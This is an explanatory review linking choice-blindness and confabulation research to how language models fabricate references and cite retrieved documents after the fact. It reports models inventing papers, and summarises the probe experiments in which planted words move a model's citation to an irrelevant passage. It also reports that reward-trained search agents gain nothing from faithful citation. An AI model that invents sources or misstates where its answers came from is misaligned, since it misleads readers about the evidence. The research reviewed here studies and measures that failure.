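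Results for political opinions are mixed as well. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish general election. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some shifted their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions.

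### Noticing without saying so

A person can notice a swap without mentioning it. Johansson and colleagues thought this very unlikely in 2013, partly because of early results from an eye-tracking study. Pupils tend to widen when something surprises us, and people's pupils in the study widened when they reported a swap but not when they missed one. However, in eye-tracking results that largely the same researchers released in 2023, pupils widened even after unreported swaps.

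That later result comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), which challenges the idea that people are blind to the swaps. In the first of two experiments, 41 people judged which of two colour photographs had scored higher for beauty in a competition. For 8 of the 30 pairs, the computer then spent five seconds showing them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to identify the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30.

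People reported 56% of the swaps immediately but identified 84% afterwards. They later identified about five in six of the swaps they had let pass. On average, they wrongly picked out less than one pair each, so they weren't guessing. The gap is clearest for the first swap, because nobody yet had a reason to be suspicious. Only 10 people reported it at the time, but 31 identified it later.

Participants gave reasons for keeping quiet, such as thinking they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake. Of the ten people who never reported a swap, nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along and given reasons for the swapped picture. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", then explained the choice anyway.

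Identifying a swap afterwards doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time. A person might remember which picture they had to explain, see on the sheet that they preferred the other one, and work out that there must have been a swap. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such hindsight may have affected the results. But before anyone had told the participants about the swaps, the researchers asked whether anything about the experiment was special, and 30 of the 41 described the changes, including some who had never objected.

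Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps than after real choices, whether or not they reported the swap. Only 16 usable trials involved swaps that people neither reported nor later identified, which is too few to tell whether their pupils reacted to those swaps.

The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like most of the earlier research. Its results were less clear, partly because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. The 23 participants reported 60% of the swaps immediately but identified only 43% afterwards. Of the swaps they had not reported, they identified 29%. They also failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had reported, so the later test must have missed some swaps that they noticed but did not report. This time, participants' pupils did widen after swaps that they neither reported nor identified.

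Wider pupils show that a person registered the change, though perhaps not consciously. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, and interpreted this as unconscious detection. Grassi and colleagues think unconscious detection is unlikely to explain their own results because so many participants said they had noticed the changes. This argument is strong for the photographs, which people could remember, but weaker for the faces.

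It isn't clear how far these results apply to the original card trick. Someone who sees the wrong picture on a screen can blame the computer or a slip of the finger, but someone holding the wrong card has to suspect the experimenter of trickery or doubt their own memory, and many people might honestly doubt their memory. In the 2005 interviews, asking whether anything had seemed odd would have added only one swap to the total. Participants in the photograph experiment were much more willing to volunteer what they had seen.

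People may also have kept quiet in 2005 because they didn't want to accuse the experimenter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found across three experiments that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. This shows that trust affects what people report, but not why. Someone who trusts the experimenter may notice the swap and politely say nothing, or may conclude that they must have chosen that card.

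### Whether people forget their choice

People may accept a swap because they have forgotten what they chose. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 women's faces were, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then showed participants their ratings and asked them to explain ten, three of which the researchers had secretly raised or lowered by three points. Participants detected 40.5% of these changes.

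After a short break, the researchers told people that they had altered some ratings, without saying which, and asked them to recall their original ones. People remembered the exact rating for 52% of the changes they had detected and 43% of those they had missed, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the altered rating as their own only about 3% of the time. The ratings they recalled shifted slightly towards the altered ones, but most were within a point of the original.

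Many people could therefore still give roughly their original answer after explaining a different one. They might have noticed the change and said nothing, or they might have been able to remember their answer but never compared it with the one on the screen. They might also have forgotten their ratings and judged the faces again, although Sagana and colleagues think this is unlikely.

*Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006) describes an earlier experiment with a different result. In a surprise memory test, people tended to remember the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. Sagana and colleagues had warned people that some ratings were wrong, which may have encouraged them to disregard what they had just seen. Forgetting may explain some cases, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for accepting a swap.

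### Mistaking a choice or changing it

Suppose someone chooses the woman on the left, receives the picture of the woman on the right, and sincerely explains why they prefer her. This may be a *choice error*, in which they are wrong about which woman they chose and believe they have a preference that they don't have. Or it may be a *choice change*, in which the swap has led them to prefer the woman on the right. They are then right about what they prefer now, and wrong only in thinking that they preferred her all along.

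The second round of choices in the 2013 experiment supports choice change, at least in some cases. A person who picks the swapped face again, with no trick involved, is acting on the preference they described. It also makes sense to believe what people say they like unless there is a good reason for doubt. Having said something different a minute earlier is a weak reason, since people change their minds. But the new preference may not last. In Singapore, the effect had disappeared after two weeks, and even after six minutes people on average still leaned towards their original choice.

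Grassi and colleagues also think people sometimes change their minds, but often know they are doing so. Several participants said the two pictures were so similar that either would do, and later correctly identified the swap. If you don't much mind which picture you get, you can accept the wrong one without being confused about yourself.

Which of these happened matters more for understanding what someone prefers than for understanding why they made the original choice. Someone who has come to like dark hair since receiving the card may describe their new preference honestly, but they are still wrong if they say that dark hair is why they picked the blonde woman.

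### What still counts as confabulation

Confabulation has to be sincere, so people who know they have the wrong picture and play along aren't confabulating. The eight people who never reported a swap but said they had given reasons for the swapped picture weren't confabulating if they noticed the swaps when they happened. Grassi and colleagues say these people "confabulated reasons", but someone who thinks the wrong picture is part of the experiment is closer to following what they take to be the instructions.

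In the 2005 study, people noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, but they didn't necessarily confabulate about the other 87%. Some probably noticed and said nothing, some gave reasons too vague to test, and some gave reasons that fitted the face they had really chosen.

The best evidence comes from people who failed to notice the swap and then explained their choice by naming a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Such a reason can't explain the original choice, so researchers can tell it is false from a single answer, without comparing groups. It is hard to believe that these people were all playing along. When the interviewer eventually described the trick and asked whether they had noticed it, they could easily have said yes, but many were surprised or even disbelieving.

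The 2005 experiment can't show how common this was. The researchers asked only the people who said they had noticed something to pick out the swapped pictures, and they didn't measure pupils. A new study could get a better estimate by giving everyone that test after the card trick, then counting the reasons that fit only the swapped face among people who still couldn't identify the swap.

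## Where do references come from when a model looks nothing up?

When models have only parametric memory to draw on, they write many accurate references, but also some to papers that don't exist. An answer can't have come from a nonexistent paper, so these references must be wrong about its source. They are as clearly false as the reasons in the card trick that fitted only the swapped-in face.

### One piece at a time

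Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of sorting customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model produced a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a journal, volume and page range. The article does not exist, but some of the surnames belong to real researchers, the first words of the title come from a real paper, and the journal is real.

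Nobody has traced how the model arrived at this particular reference, but the general process is the same as for any other text. The request asked for authors first, so the model started with a surname that fits the topic. That surname made some co-authors and title words more likely than others. The title then made a marketing journal likely, and the journal made certain numbers likely. Written as probabilities, the chance of a given reference is

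P(authors | request) × P(title | request, authors) × P(journal | request, authors, title) × P(year and numbers | everything so far)

The model generates each part of a reference based on how well it fits the text so far, without checking whether the whole reference matches a real paper. A real reference comes out intact only if the training text repeated it so often that each part makes the next almost certain. Otherwise, the model may continue with a part from a different paper.

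In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found many made-up titles that looked like mixtures of real ones. For example, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" could be a blend of a real title about grid computing and another about access control in the cloud.

A model can reproduce a common pattern instead of the correct detail even when it can search the web. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, found that a Claude model with web search changed the author name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad". Software that copies the entry straight from a database avoids this error.

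### Famous papers and obscure ones

Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand to see which were correct. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 named a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

Niimi used the number of times other works had cited a paper as a rough measure of how often it appeared in the training data. For references to real papers, he then scored how closely the model's version resembled the true record, where 1 is a perfect match. The line that best fitted the results was

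similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

On average, then, a paper with 100 citations would score about 0.53 and one with 10,000 about 0.94.

Niimi concludes that the model reproduces records almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,250 citations. That number is only the citation count of the least-cited paper in a group of near-perfect results, and the model still made mistakes on some much more famous papers. For the paper by Lewis and Perez that introduced RAG, which had 12,218 citations, GPT-4.1 got the title and first authors right but gave the year as 2023 instead of 2020 and named a journal that never published it. Another record combined the author names from a famous paper on generative adversarial networks with a title that sounded like a survey of the subject. Several well-known papers in that area have similar titles, and the model seems to have merged them.

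Titles and first authors were accurate at lower citation counts than co-authors and journals were. This may be because blogs and lecture notes often mention a paper's title and first author, while the full details rarely appear outside reference lists. Other studies have found a similar pattern, including *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), which reports that titles are consistently the most accurate part of real references and DOIs, the codes that identify papers online, are the least accurate.

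The year was an exception, because models were no more likely to get it right for famous papers. Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when the topic was most active. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, since it asked for recent papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four faulty references that Niimi compares with the true records are dated 2023.

### Facts without source labels

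Even when a model gives an accurate reference from memory, the reference doesn't show where the model learned the fact. During training, the model predicts each next token, and software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more likely. A fact may appear in thousands of documents, each of which changes the weights, but nothing records which document caused which change. The training text may not even include a document's title or web address. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, attribute models' unreliable citations to this neglect of sources in standard training.

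A model can also learn to cite an article that was never in its training data. If hundreds of papers cite the same article for the same claim, the model can learn that the claim and the reference go together. It then cites the article because that reference usually follows the claim. People in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did something similar when they explained a choice by what usually causes such choices.

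### How often models make references up

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. Their software could read 331,809 of the references, and it couldn't match the titles of 50.3% of these to any real work. The unmatched share ranged from 14.23% for a DeepSeek model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan, and was 21.84% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.92% for GPT-5. The researchers checked 400 of the rejected references by hand and agreed with the software on 98%.

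The researchers turned on online search for some requests and pooled the results, so these figures don't cover memory alone. Search made no consistent difference, but they enabled it through another company's service, which may not have activated the models' full search tools.

The share of references that were fake rose with their stated publication year, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Recent papers have had less time to be cited, and some came out after the models' training data ended.

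*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) compared ten small and mid-sized models in four academic fields and checked 69,557 references against three databases. The fabrication rate fell from 45.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for its successor, GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These headline figures probably overstate how many of the cited papers don't exist. Naser's software scored each reference from 0 to 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted anything below 80 as fabricated, so a real paper with a garbled author list could be counted as fabricated. Naser had another AI model search the web for 75 references that scored from 65 to 79, and it found that 71 were real. Lowering the cutoff to 65 gives considerably lower fabrication rates.

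| Model | Counted as fabricated below 80 | Counted as fabricated below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

OpenAI's newer model still does better and Anthropic's still does worse, but both changes are much smaller. GPT-5-mini wrote fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini, so it may have improved partly by leaving out doubtful ones.

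The totals also seem to include an easier task, in which Naser gave the models a list of papers and asked them to pick five. When the models had to come up with papers themselves, the rate at the stricter cutoff was 55.0% for "seminal" papers and 74.1% for recent ones. The rate for all references together was only 41.7%, lower than either, so the totals can't cover the harder task alone. The rates for references written purely from memory must therefore be higher than the headline figures.

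Naser also concludes that models fabricate references only when asked for them, because none of the 3,030 answers in a comparison condition contained any. But the instructions in that condition told the models not to cite anything, so it can't show what they would do without instructions about citing.

Neither audit shows how well the best current systems do. Xu and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and Naser deliberately left out the largest models and those designed for extended reasoning.

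### Fabricated references in published papers

Authors don't always remove a model's false references before they publish. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. Software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 research assistants reviewed these by hand and confirmed that 739 were invalid, or about one in every 3,000 of all the references checked. The invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total.

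The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. Many of these errors can't have come from language models, since some date from before ChatGPT. For example, sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real article, probably because a citation button on a popular website supplied it and authors copied it without checking. Other references look much more like a model's output. One paper from 2025 cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*, but the researchers found no trace of it.

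In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. To account for older errors, they measured how much the share of titles they couldn't find had risen since language models came into wide use. By August 2025, it had risen by 0.27 percentage points in a large collection of biomedical journal articles, 0.39 points on the preprint site arXiv and 1.91 points on SSRN, a site for working papers in the social sciences. If the trend continued to the end of the year, there would be 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 across the four collections they studied.

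This method can't identify which references are fabricated, and something other than language models could have contributed to the rise. But the rise was larger in fields where the wording of abstracts suggested heavier use of AI. When Zhao and colleagues could match an author listed in a false reference to a real person, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than authors in comparable real references. This fits the way models assemble references, because prolific authors' names appear more often in training data and a model is therefore more likely to generate them.

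### Asking a model who wrote it

Agrawal and colleagues devised a test in 2023 that can often detect a fabricated reference without looking it up. They borrowed the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare their stories. The researchers asked a model who wrote a given title, and repeated the question in separate sessions so that it couldn't see its earlier answers. If the training data contained the reference often enough, the model should name the same authors each time. If the model made up the title, it has to make up the authors too, and the names may differ between sessions.

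One of their examples is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The answers included these three:

1. Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein
2. Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai
3. Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff

To score a title, the model compares each pair of answers and estimates how much they overlap, from 0% to 100%. No name appears twice here, so the score is (0 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0, and the title is probably invented. Suppose that for another title the model named the same two authors in two sessions and only one of them in the third. The overlaps might be 100%, 50% and 50%, for a score of 67%. The user chooses the cutoff, and a higher one will reject more real papers.

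The researchers tried this on 1,000 titles from each of six models. They counted a title as invented if a web search for the exact title found nothing. By that measure, GPT-4 did best, inventing 46.8% of its titles. Given one real and one invented GPT-4 title chosen at random, the test would score the real one higher about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking GPT-4 directly whether the title existed worked about as well, but asking about authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two kinds of question worked best for every model.

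The test fails when an invented title closely resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors in all three sessions. Those two wrote a real book, *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also reject a real paper if the model has learned its title but not its authors.

Newer studies have found that repeating the original request can also help distinguish real references from fabricated ones. In Naser's audit, references that a model gave in only one of three runs were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave at least twice. Agreement between models was even more informative. Of the titles that came from three or more models, 95.6% were real, compared with 16.5% of those that came from a single model. These figures use the strict cutoff, so some of the rejected titles were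 probably real.

Asking models directly whether a reference is valid still has problems. Xu and colleagues asked their 13 models this about references from published papers. Half the references were invalid, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, but the models averaged only 38%. Ignorance alone can't easily explain a score that low, and the way the models interpreted the question may have contributed.

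Even when the answers agree, they are evidence only that the reference exists.

### Training models to name their sources

If models lose track of sources because the training text has no labels, one solution is to add them. Khalifa and colleagues tried this with 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people. They gave each document a code made from the first letters of people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", and trained an existing model on the labelled documents. They then used questions about some of the documents to teach the model to give an answer followed by the right code. When asked about the remaining documents, the model could name the source reasonably well. But it did not learn to connect the code with the individual facts in a document when the code appeared only at the end.

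In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved on to real text, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, and used titles as labels. When they simply added the title to the text, only 2.4% of a small Qwen model's citations on science questions named the paper that the question came from. They then generated extra training material, with about seven times as much text as the original documents, to train the model to link titles to facts and facts to titles. This raised the figure to 32.6% but barely changed the accuracy of the answers.

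Repeating the documents didn't have the same effect. In a related test, a model trained repeatedly on the labelled text named the title 74.6% of the time when it saw the whole document, but only 6.0% of the time when it saw just the question and its own answer. With the extra material, those figures were 95.2% and 54.2%. Recognizing a document is evidently much easier for a model than working back from a single fact to the document that contained it.

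In these experiments, software restricted the model's citations to titles in the collection, so it could choose the wrong title but couldn't invent one. GPT-4.1, which had neither that restriction nor the special training, scored 93% for answer accuracy on the science questions, yet none of its citations named the expected paper. That comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, since a different paper might have supported its answer just as well.

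Even when a model cites a correct title, it may have learned the fact elsewhere. The Qwen model had probably learned many of the facts in its original training, before it saw any labels. Part of the new training also taught it to cite post hoc, by having it predict which document supported a finished answer. The best evidence that it can cite its true source comes from made-up documents, written after its original training, whose facts it couldn't have learned anywhere else. For these facts, 24.4% of its citations named the right document.

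### How people remember where they learned something

The central idea of *Source Monitoring* (1993), by the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay, is that human memories don't usually come with source labels either. They argue that people work out where a memory came from using what else comes back with it, such as a voice, a place, a feeling or the effort of thinking something through. A memory full of sights and sounds probably came from a real event, while one with traces of mental effort may have been imagined. People can also reason about the source, for example by realizing that Anna can't have told them a story because they heard it before they met her. Mistakes are more likely when few details come back, when two possible sources are similar, or when a person doesn't check carefully.

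People sometimes remember a fact but entirely forget its source, which psychologists call source amnesia. In *Retrieval Without Recollection*, Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) taught patients with memory disorders invented facts about people. The patients later recalled some of the facts but often couldn't remember that anyone in the experiment had told them. Most people have a mild form of this for general knowledge. They know that Paris is the capital of France but don't remember when they learned it.

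Confabulation after brain damage can be more extreme. The patient Henry remembered that he was married but was wrong by decades about how long. Under the source monitoring account, he assigned a real memory to the wrong time and failed to reject an answer that didn't fit with having four children. The neurologist Armin Schnider puts more weight on patients' failure to filter out memories that have nothing to do with the present.

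In *Two Types of Confabulation* (1987), the psychiatrist Michael Kopelman separated false memories that patients volunteer from those they give only in answer to a question. He argued that the second kind may be a normal response to a weak memory, since healthy people make similar mistakes after a long delay. A model's fabricated reference is more like the second kind. When someone asks for a source and the model has learned too little to reproduce one, it makes up something plausible.

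The resemblance to human confabulation is closest when a model gives a correct answer and then the wrong reference, as GPT-4.1 did on the science questions. The model retains the fact but reconstructs the source, with a bias towards whatever is familiar. Both people and models can also combine pieces of several real memories or references into one that never existed.

A person who forgets where they heard something still heard it on a particular occasion, and a photograph or a chance remark may later remind them of some part of it, such as the speaker's voice or the place. Standard training leaves a model with nothing comparable to a memory of reading a document, so it can only select a reference by how well it fits the claim.

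Brain damage also disrupts a system that normally keeps better track of the past, whereas a model that fabricates a reference hasn't lost an ability it once had. This is why Huang and colleagues had to teach their model the connection between facts and titles from scratch. Henry was wrong about a marriage that really took place, but as far as anyone can tell, Alex Brown and James Wilson never wrote a paper on watermarking that the model could have reproduced incorrectly.

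## Does a model with documents in front of it use the ones it cites?

A model with retrieved documents in its context has less need to make up references, because it can cite the documents by number. But it may still answer from what it learned in training and look for a document to cite afterward. Two groups of researchers have tested for this with the planting probe. In both experiments, copying words from an answer into a document that didn't answer the question sometimes led the model to cite that document instead. This is good evidence that matching words can affect which document a model cites, but weaker evidence about where its answers came from.

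### How the planting probe works

Suppose someone asks a RAG system which penguin is the biggest. The model answers that it is the emperor penguin and cites a document that gives the bird's height. The researchers then take three steps:

1. They copy a few words from the answer, such as "emperor penguin", and add them to a document that the model did not cite for that statement.
2. They ask the question again with the altered document in the context. The document that supports the answer is still there too.
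3. They check whether the model now cites the altered document for the same statement.

A document about another subject gives no information about which penguin is biggest, even if it happens to end with "emperor penguin". If the model cites such a document, Wallat and colleagues take this as a sign of post-rationalization.

### The first results

In 2024, Wallat and colleagues tried the probe on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to write answers with citations. They used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, they gave the model the five highest-ranked passages from a search.

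The planted words were short, averaging two to four tokens. When the researchers added them to a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for documents the model had labelled relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had already cited for something else. These percentages cover only the 63% to 70% of cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer.

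The experiment measured how often the model cited a document after researchers had planted the model's own words in it. It didn't measure what share of the model's original citations were unfaithful, but the abstract describes the result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. Others, including *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), have repeated that description.

### A template with the answer first

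The way Command R+ writes its answers may have made its citations easier to move. Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-r-plus*, the documentation for the model, includes the template, which tells the model to write four things in order:

1. the numbers of the relevant documents
2. the numbers of the documents it should cite
3. an answer without any citations
4. a "grounded answer", with marks around each fact that comes from a document

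In Cohere's sample output for the penguin question, the two answers have identical wording. The model already has a finished answer in its context when it adds citations, so it can place them by looking for a document that contains each phrase, which would make a planted phrase easy to match.

However, the order doesn't prove that the citations are post hoc, because the model lists the documents to cite before it writes either answer. A document could therefore influence the first answer even though the model cites it only in the second.

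Cohere still uses this order by default. Cohere's *RAG Citations*, which covers a model from May 2026, describes an "accurate" mode that adds citations after the whole answer and a "fast" mode that adds them as the model writes. According to Cohere, citations in the fast mode appear at the exact moment the model uses a source, but a citation's position can't establish that by itself. Running the probe in both modes would at least show whether writing the answer first makes citations easier to move.

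### Heath Ledger and the cartoon

In 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model with about 7 billion parameters. They gave it five numbered passages and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They planted the four consecutive words from each sentence that had the most characters.

In one example, the researchers asked Qwen who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. Qwen answered that Heath Ledger does and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that describes his role in the film. Passage 4 summarized a Batman cartoon called "Christmas with the Joker" and didn't mention Ledger or the film. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4 and asked again. Qwen wrote the same sentence but cited passage 4, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

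The planted words aren't a complete statement, since they stop before the name of the role. But they match Qwen's sentence exactly, whereas the article has "Ledger played the Joker". The cartoon summary already mentioned Batman and the Joker, so a reader could guess how the unfinished sentence ended, but a cartoon plot still isn't a better source than an article about the actor.

### What happens without the planted words

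Any change to the context can affect what a model writes, so a model might cite the altered document for some reason other than the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each run with a control that left the words out, which Wallat and colleagues had not done. They calculated

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

For example, if a model cited the passage in 20% of planted runs and 5% of controls, the planted words would account for 15 of those 20 percentage points.

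In their main test, they planted four words in a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited. The control rate is zero by design. Removing the words restores the original context exactly, and because the software always picked the highest-scoring token, the model repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage. The same reasoning would apply to the 57% for Command R+ if that model also gave the same answer every time.

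Khan and Bhuyan replaced one of the passages with one from a different question. The model might cite the new passage even without any planted words, so they couldn't assume that the control rate was zero. They ran 7,625 controls, including some for three other models, and the models cited the new passage in only 17 of them.

The control matters most when the model already cites the altered passage for another sentence. Suppose an answer cites passage 1 for Ledger's role and passage 2 for the director's name, and researchers copy the words about Ledger into passage 2. If they count a citation of passage 2 anywhere in the new answer, they will usually find one, because passage 2 is still the source for the director's name.

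Counting this way, Khan and Bhuyan found that Qwen cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of planted runs. The control rate was 100%, because they had selected passages that the model already cited, so the attributable rate was negative, between −10.4 and −21.1 points. Without the control, the planted rate might look like very widespread post-rationalization.

They avoided this problem by checking only the citation on the sentence that supplied the planted words. Wallat and colleagues also set out to count citations for the planted statement itself, so their 55% may not have the same flaw. However, they had no control runs to confirm this.

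The table gives Qwen's attributable rates when Khan and Bhuyan checked the particular sentence.

| Questions | Retrieved passage the answer did not cite | Passage from another question | Passage already cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 10.6% |

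The last column is less reliable for the first three sets of questions because each produced only 61 to 123 suitable sentences. The first column is based on 319 to 864 sentences per set.

Khan and Bhuyan's main result is that about one in seven citations is unfaithful for questions based on Wikipedia. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate for QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia, is closer to one in eleven. RAGTruth has a much lower rate, but it uses text from the web and has longer answers, and the researchers can't tell which difference explains the lower rate. For 37% of the questions in Natural Questions, all five passages came from the same document, so some citations may have moved only to another part of the right article.

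### What a moved citation proves

The Ledger example shows that a few matching words can change a citation while the answer stays the same. It doesn't show whether the answer came from Qwen's training or from the article about Ledger, which was in the context both times. In either case, the citation would move if Qwen wrote its answer first and then chose a citation by looking for similar words.

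The probe can't establish Khan and Bhuyan's claim that the model "knew the answer". They could rule out memory by asking about invented facts that appear only in the supplied passages. If citations moved just as often for those questions, a moved citation would not be a sign that the answer came from memory.

A citation that stays in place is also weak evidence that the model used the document. In the Berlin example, a model that answered from memory and cited only the document that names the capital would pass the probe, but its citation would still be unfaithful. The rates in the table are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unfaithful citations.

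The planted words might also influence the second answer. Qwen could have taken "Heath Ledger plays the" from the cartoon passage in the second run, even though it had used the article in the first. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the model still gets its answer from the same place after the change, and that checking this would require looking at the model's internal activity.

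Khan and Bhuyan raise another possible explanation, that the model cites the altered passage in a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. Their prompt tells it to use only the numbered passages, and after the planting, some of the answer's words are in the altered passage. They did not check any of the moved citations by hand to see how often this explanation was plausible.

The answer also may not have stayed the same every time. Khan and Bhuyan matched the original sentence to the sentence in the new answer that shared the most words with it, provided the two had at least 30% of their distinct words in common. "Heath Ledger plays the Joker" and "Jack Nicholson plays the Joker" share three of seven distinct words, or 43%, so a different answer could count as a match. Wallat and colleagues were stricter, counting only cases where the original statement reappeared.

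### Why matching words attract citations

Matching words often finds the right source. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared language models with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. The task was to find the passage that supported an answer to a scientific question. When the answer and the passage shared many words, BM25 and the best model were both right 88.6% of the time. In the quarter of cases with the least overlap, BM25 was right 30% of the time and the model 53%.

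A model could learn to rely on matching words because this usually works, but a passage that contradicts a claim may use all the same words as one that supports it.

The name matching that van Dort and Heuss found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a related shortcut. They asked the model for the capital of Uganda, giving it either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They could restore or remove the citation just by copying the model's internal activity at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other.

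When the model had failed to cite a relevant document, they also found that strengthening the parts involved in citation by 20% produced the missing citation more than 90% of the time and barely affected whether answers were correct. This fits their suggestion that citing and answering are partly separate processes. However, the match they found was between the document and the question, while the planting probe creates one between the document and the answer.

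### Why the two studies got different rates

The two studies got similar results on Natural Questions when they planted words in random documents, with rates of 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen. For documents that were relevant but uncited, the rates were 57% for Command R+ and 14.0% for Qwen. The studies differed in too many ways to say that Command R+ cites less faithfully.

The studies differed in which documents they counted as relevant. Wallat and colleagues used documents that Command R+ itself had labelled relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any passage that the search had returned and the answer hadn't cited. The documents Command R+ had labelled relevant were probably already closer to being cited.

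Command R+ could also cite several documents for the same phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep its original citation, a smaller mistake than replacing a good source with a bad one. Qwen had to drop its original citation to cite the altered passage, because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence and discarded answers that broke this rule.

The planted words also differed. For Command R+, they were phrases the model had marked as coming from a document, often complete names or titles. Khan and Bhuyan chose theirs by counting characters, so they sometimes got fragments like "Heath Ledger plays the". Command R+ also wrote its complete answer before adding citations, whereas Qwen added citations as it wrote.

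Differences in scoring explain only part of the gap. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those where the original words didn't reappear. If Wallat and colleagues had done the same, and no altered document had received a citation in the extra cases, their 57% would have fallen to between 36% and 40%. Khan and Bhuyan also found that the words they planted appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even without the planting, so finding those words in an answer doesn't show that the planting had any effect.

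### Rewarding correct answers

Developers often train search agents, models that can run their own searches, by rewarding them for correct answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other researchers had trained from it. All four models received the same passages and instructions. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to a retrieved passage that it hadn't originally cited.

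| Questions | Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was clearly better than Qwen. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3 points worse. This makes sense because an agent that found the right answer lost no reward for citing the wrong passage. R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search, but these didn't depend on its citations either.

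The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The researchers also turned off the agents' own searches so that every model saw the same evidence. This made the comparison fairer, but the agents were no longer doing the task they had been trained for. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for Qwen, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The study also had no version trained on the same material without rewards, so the effect of the rewards is hard to separate from that of the other training.

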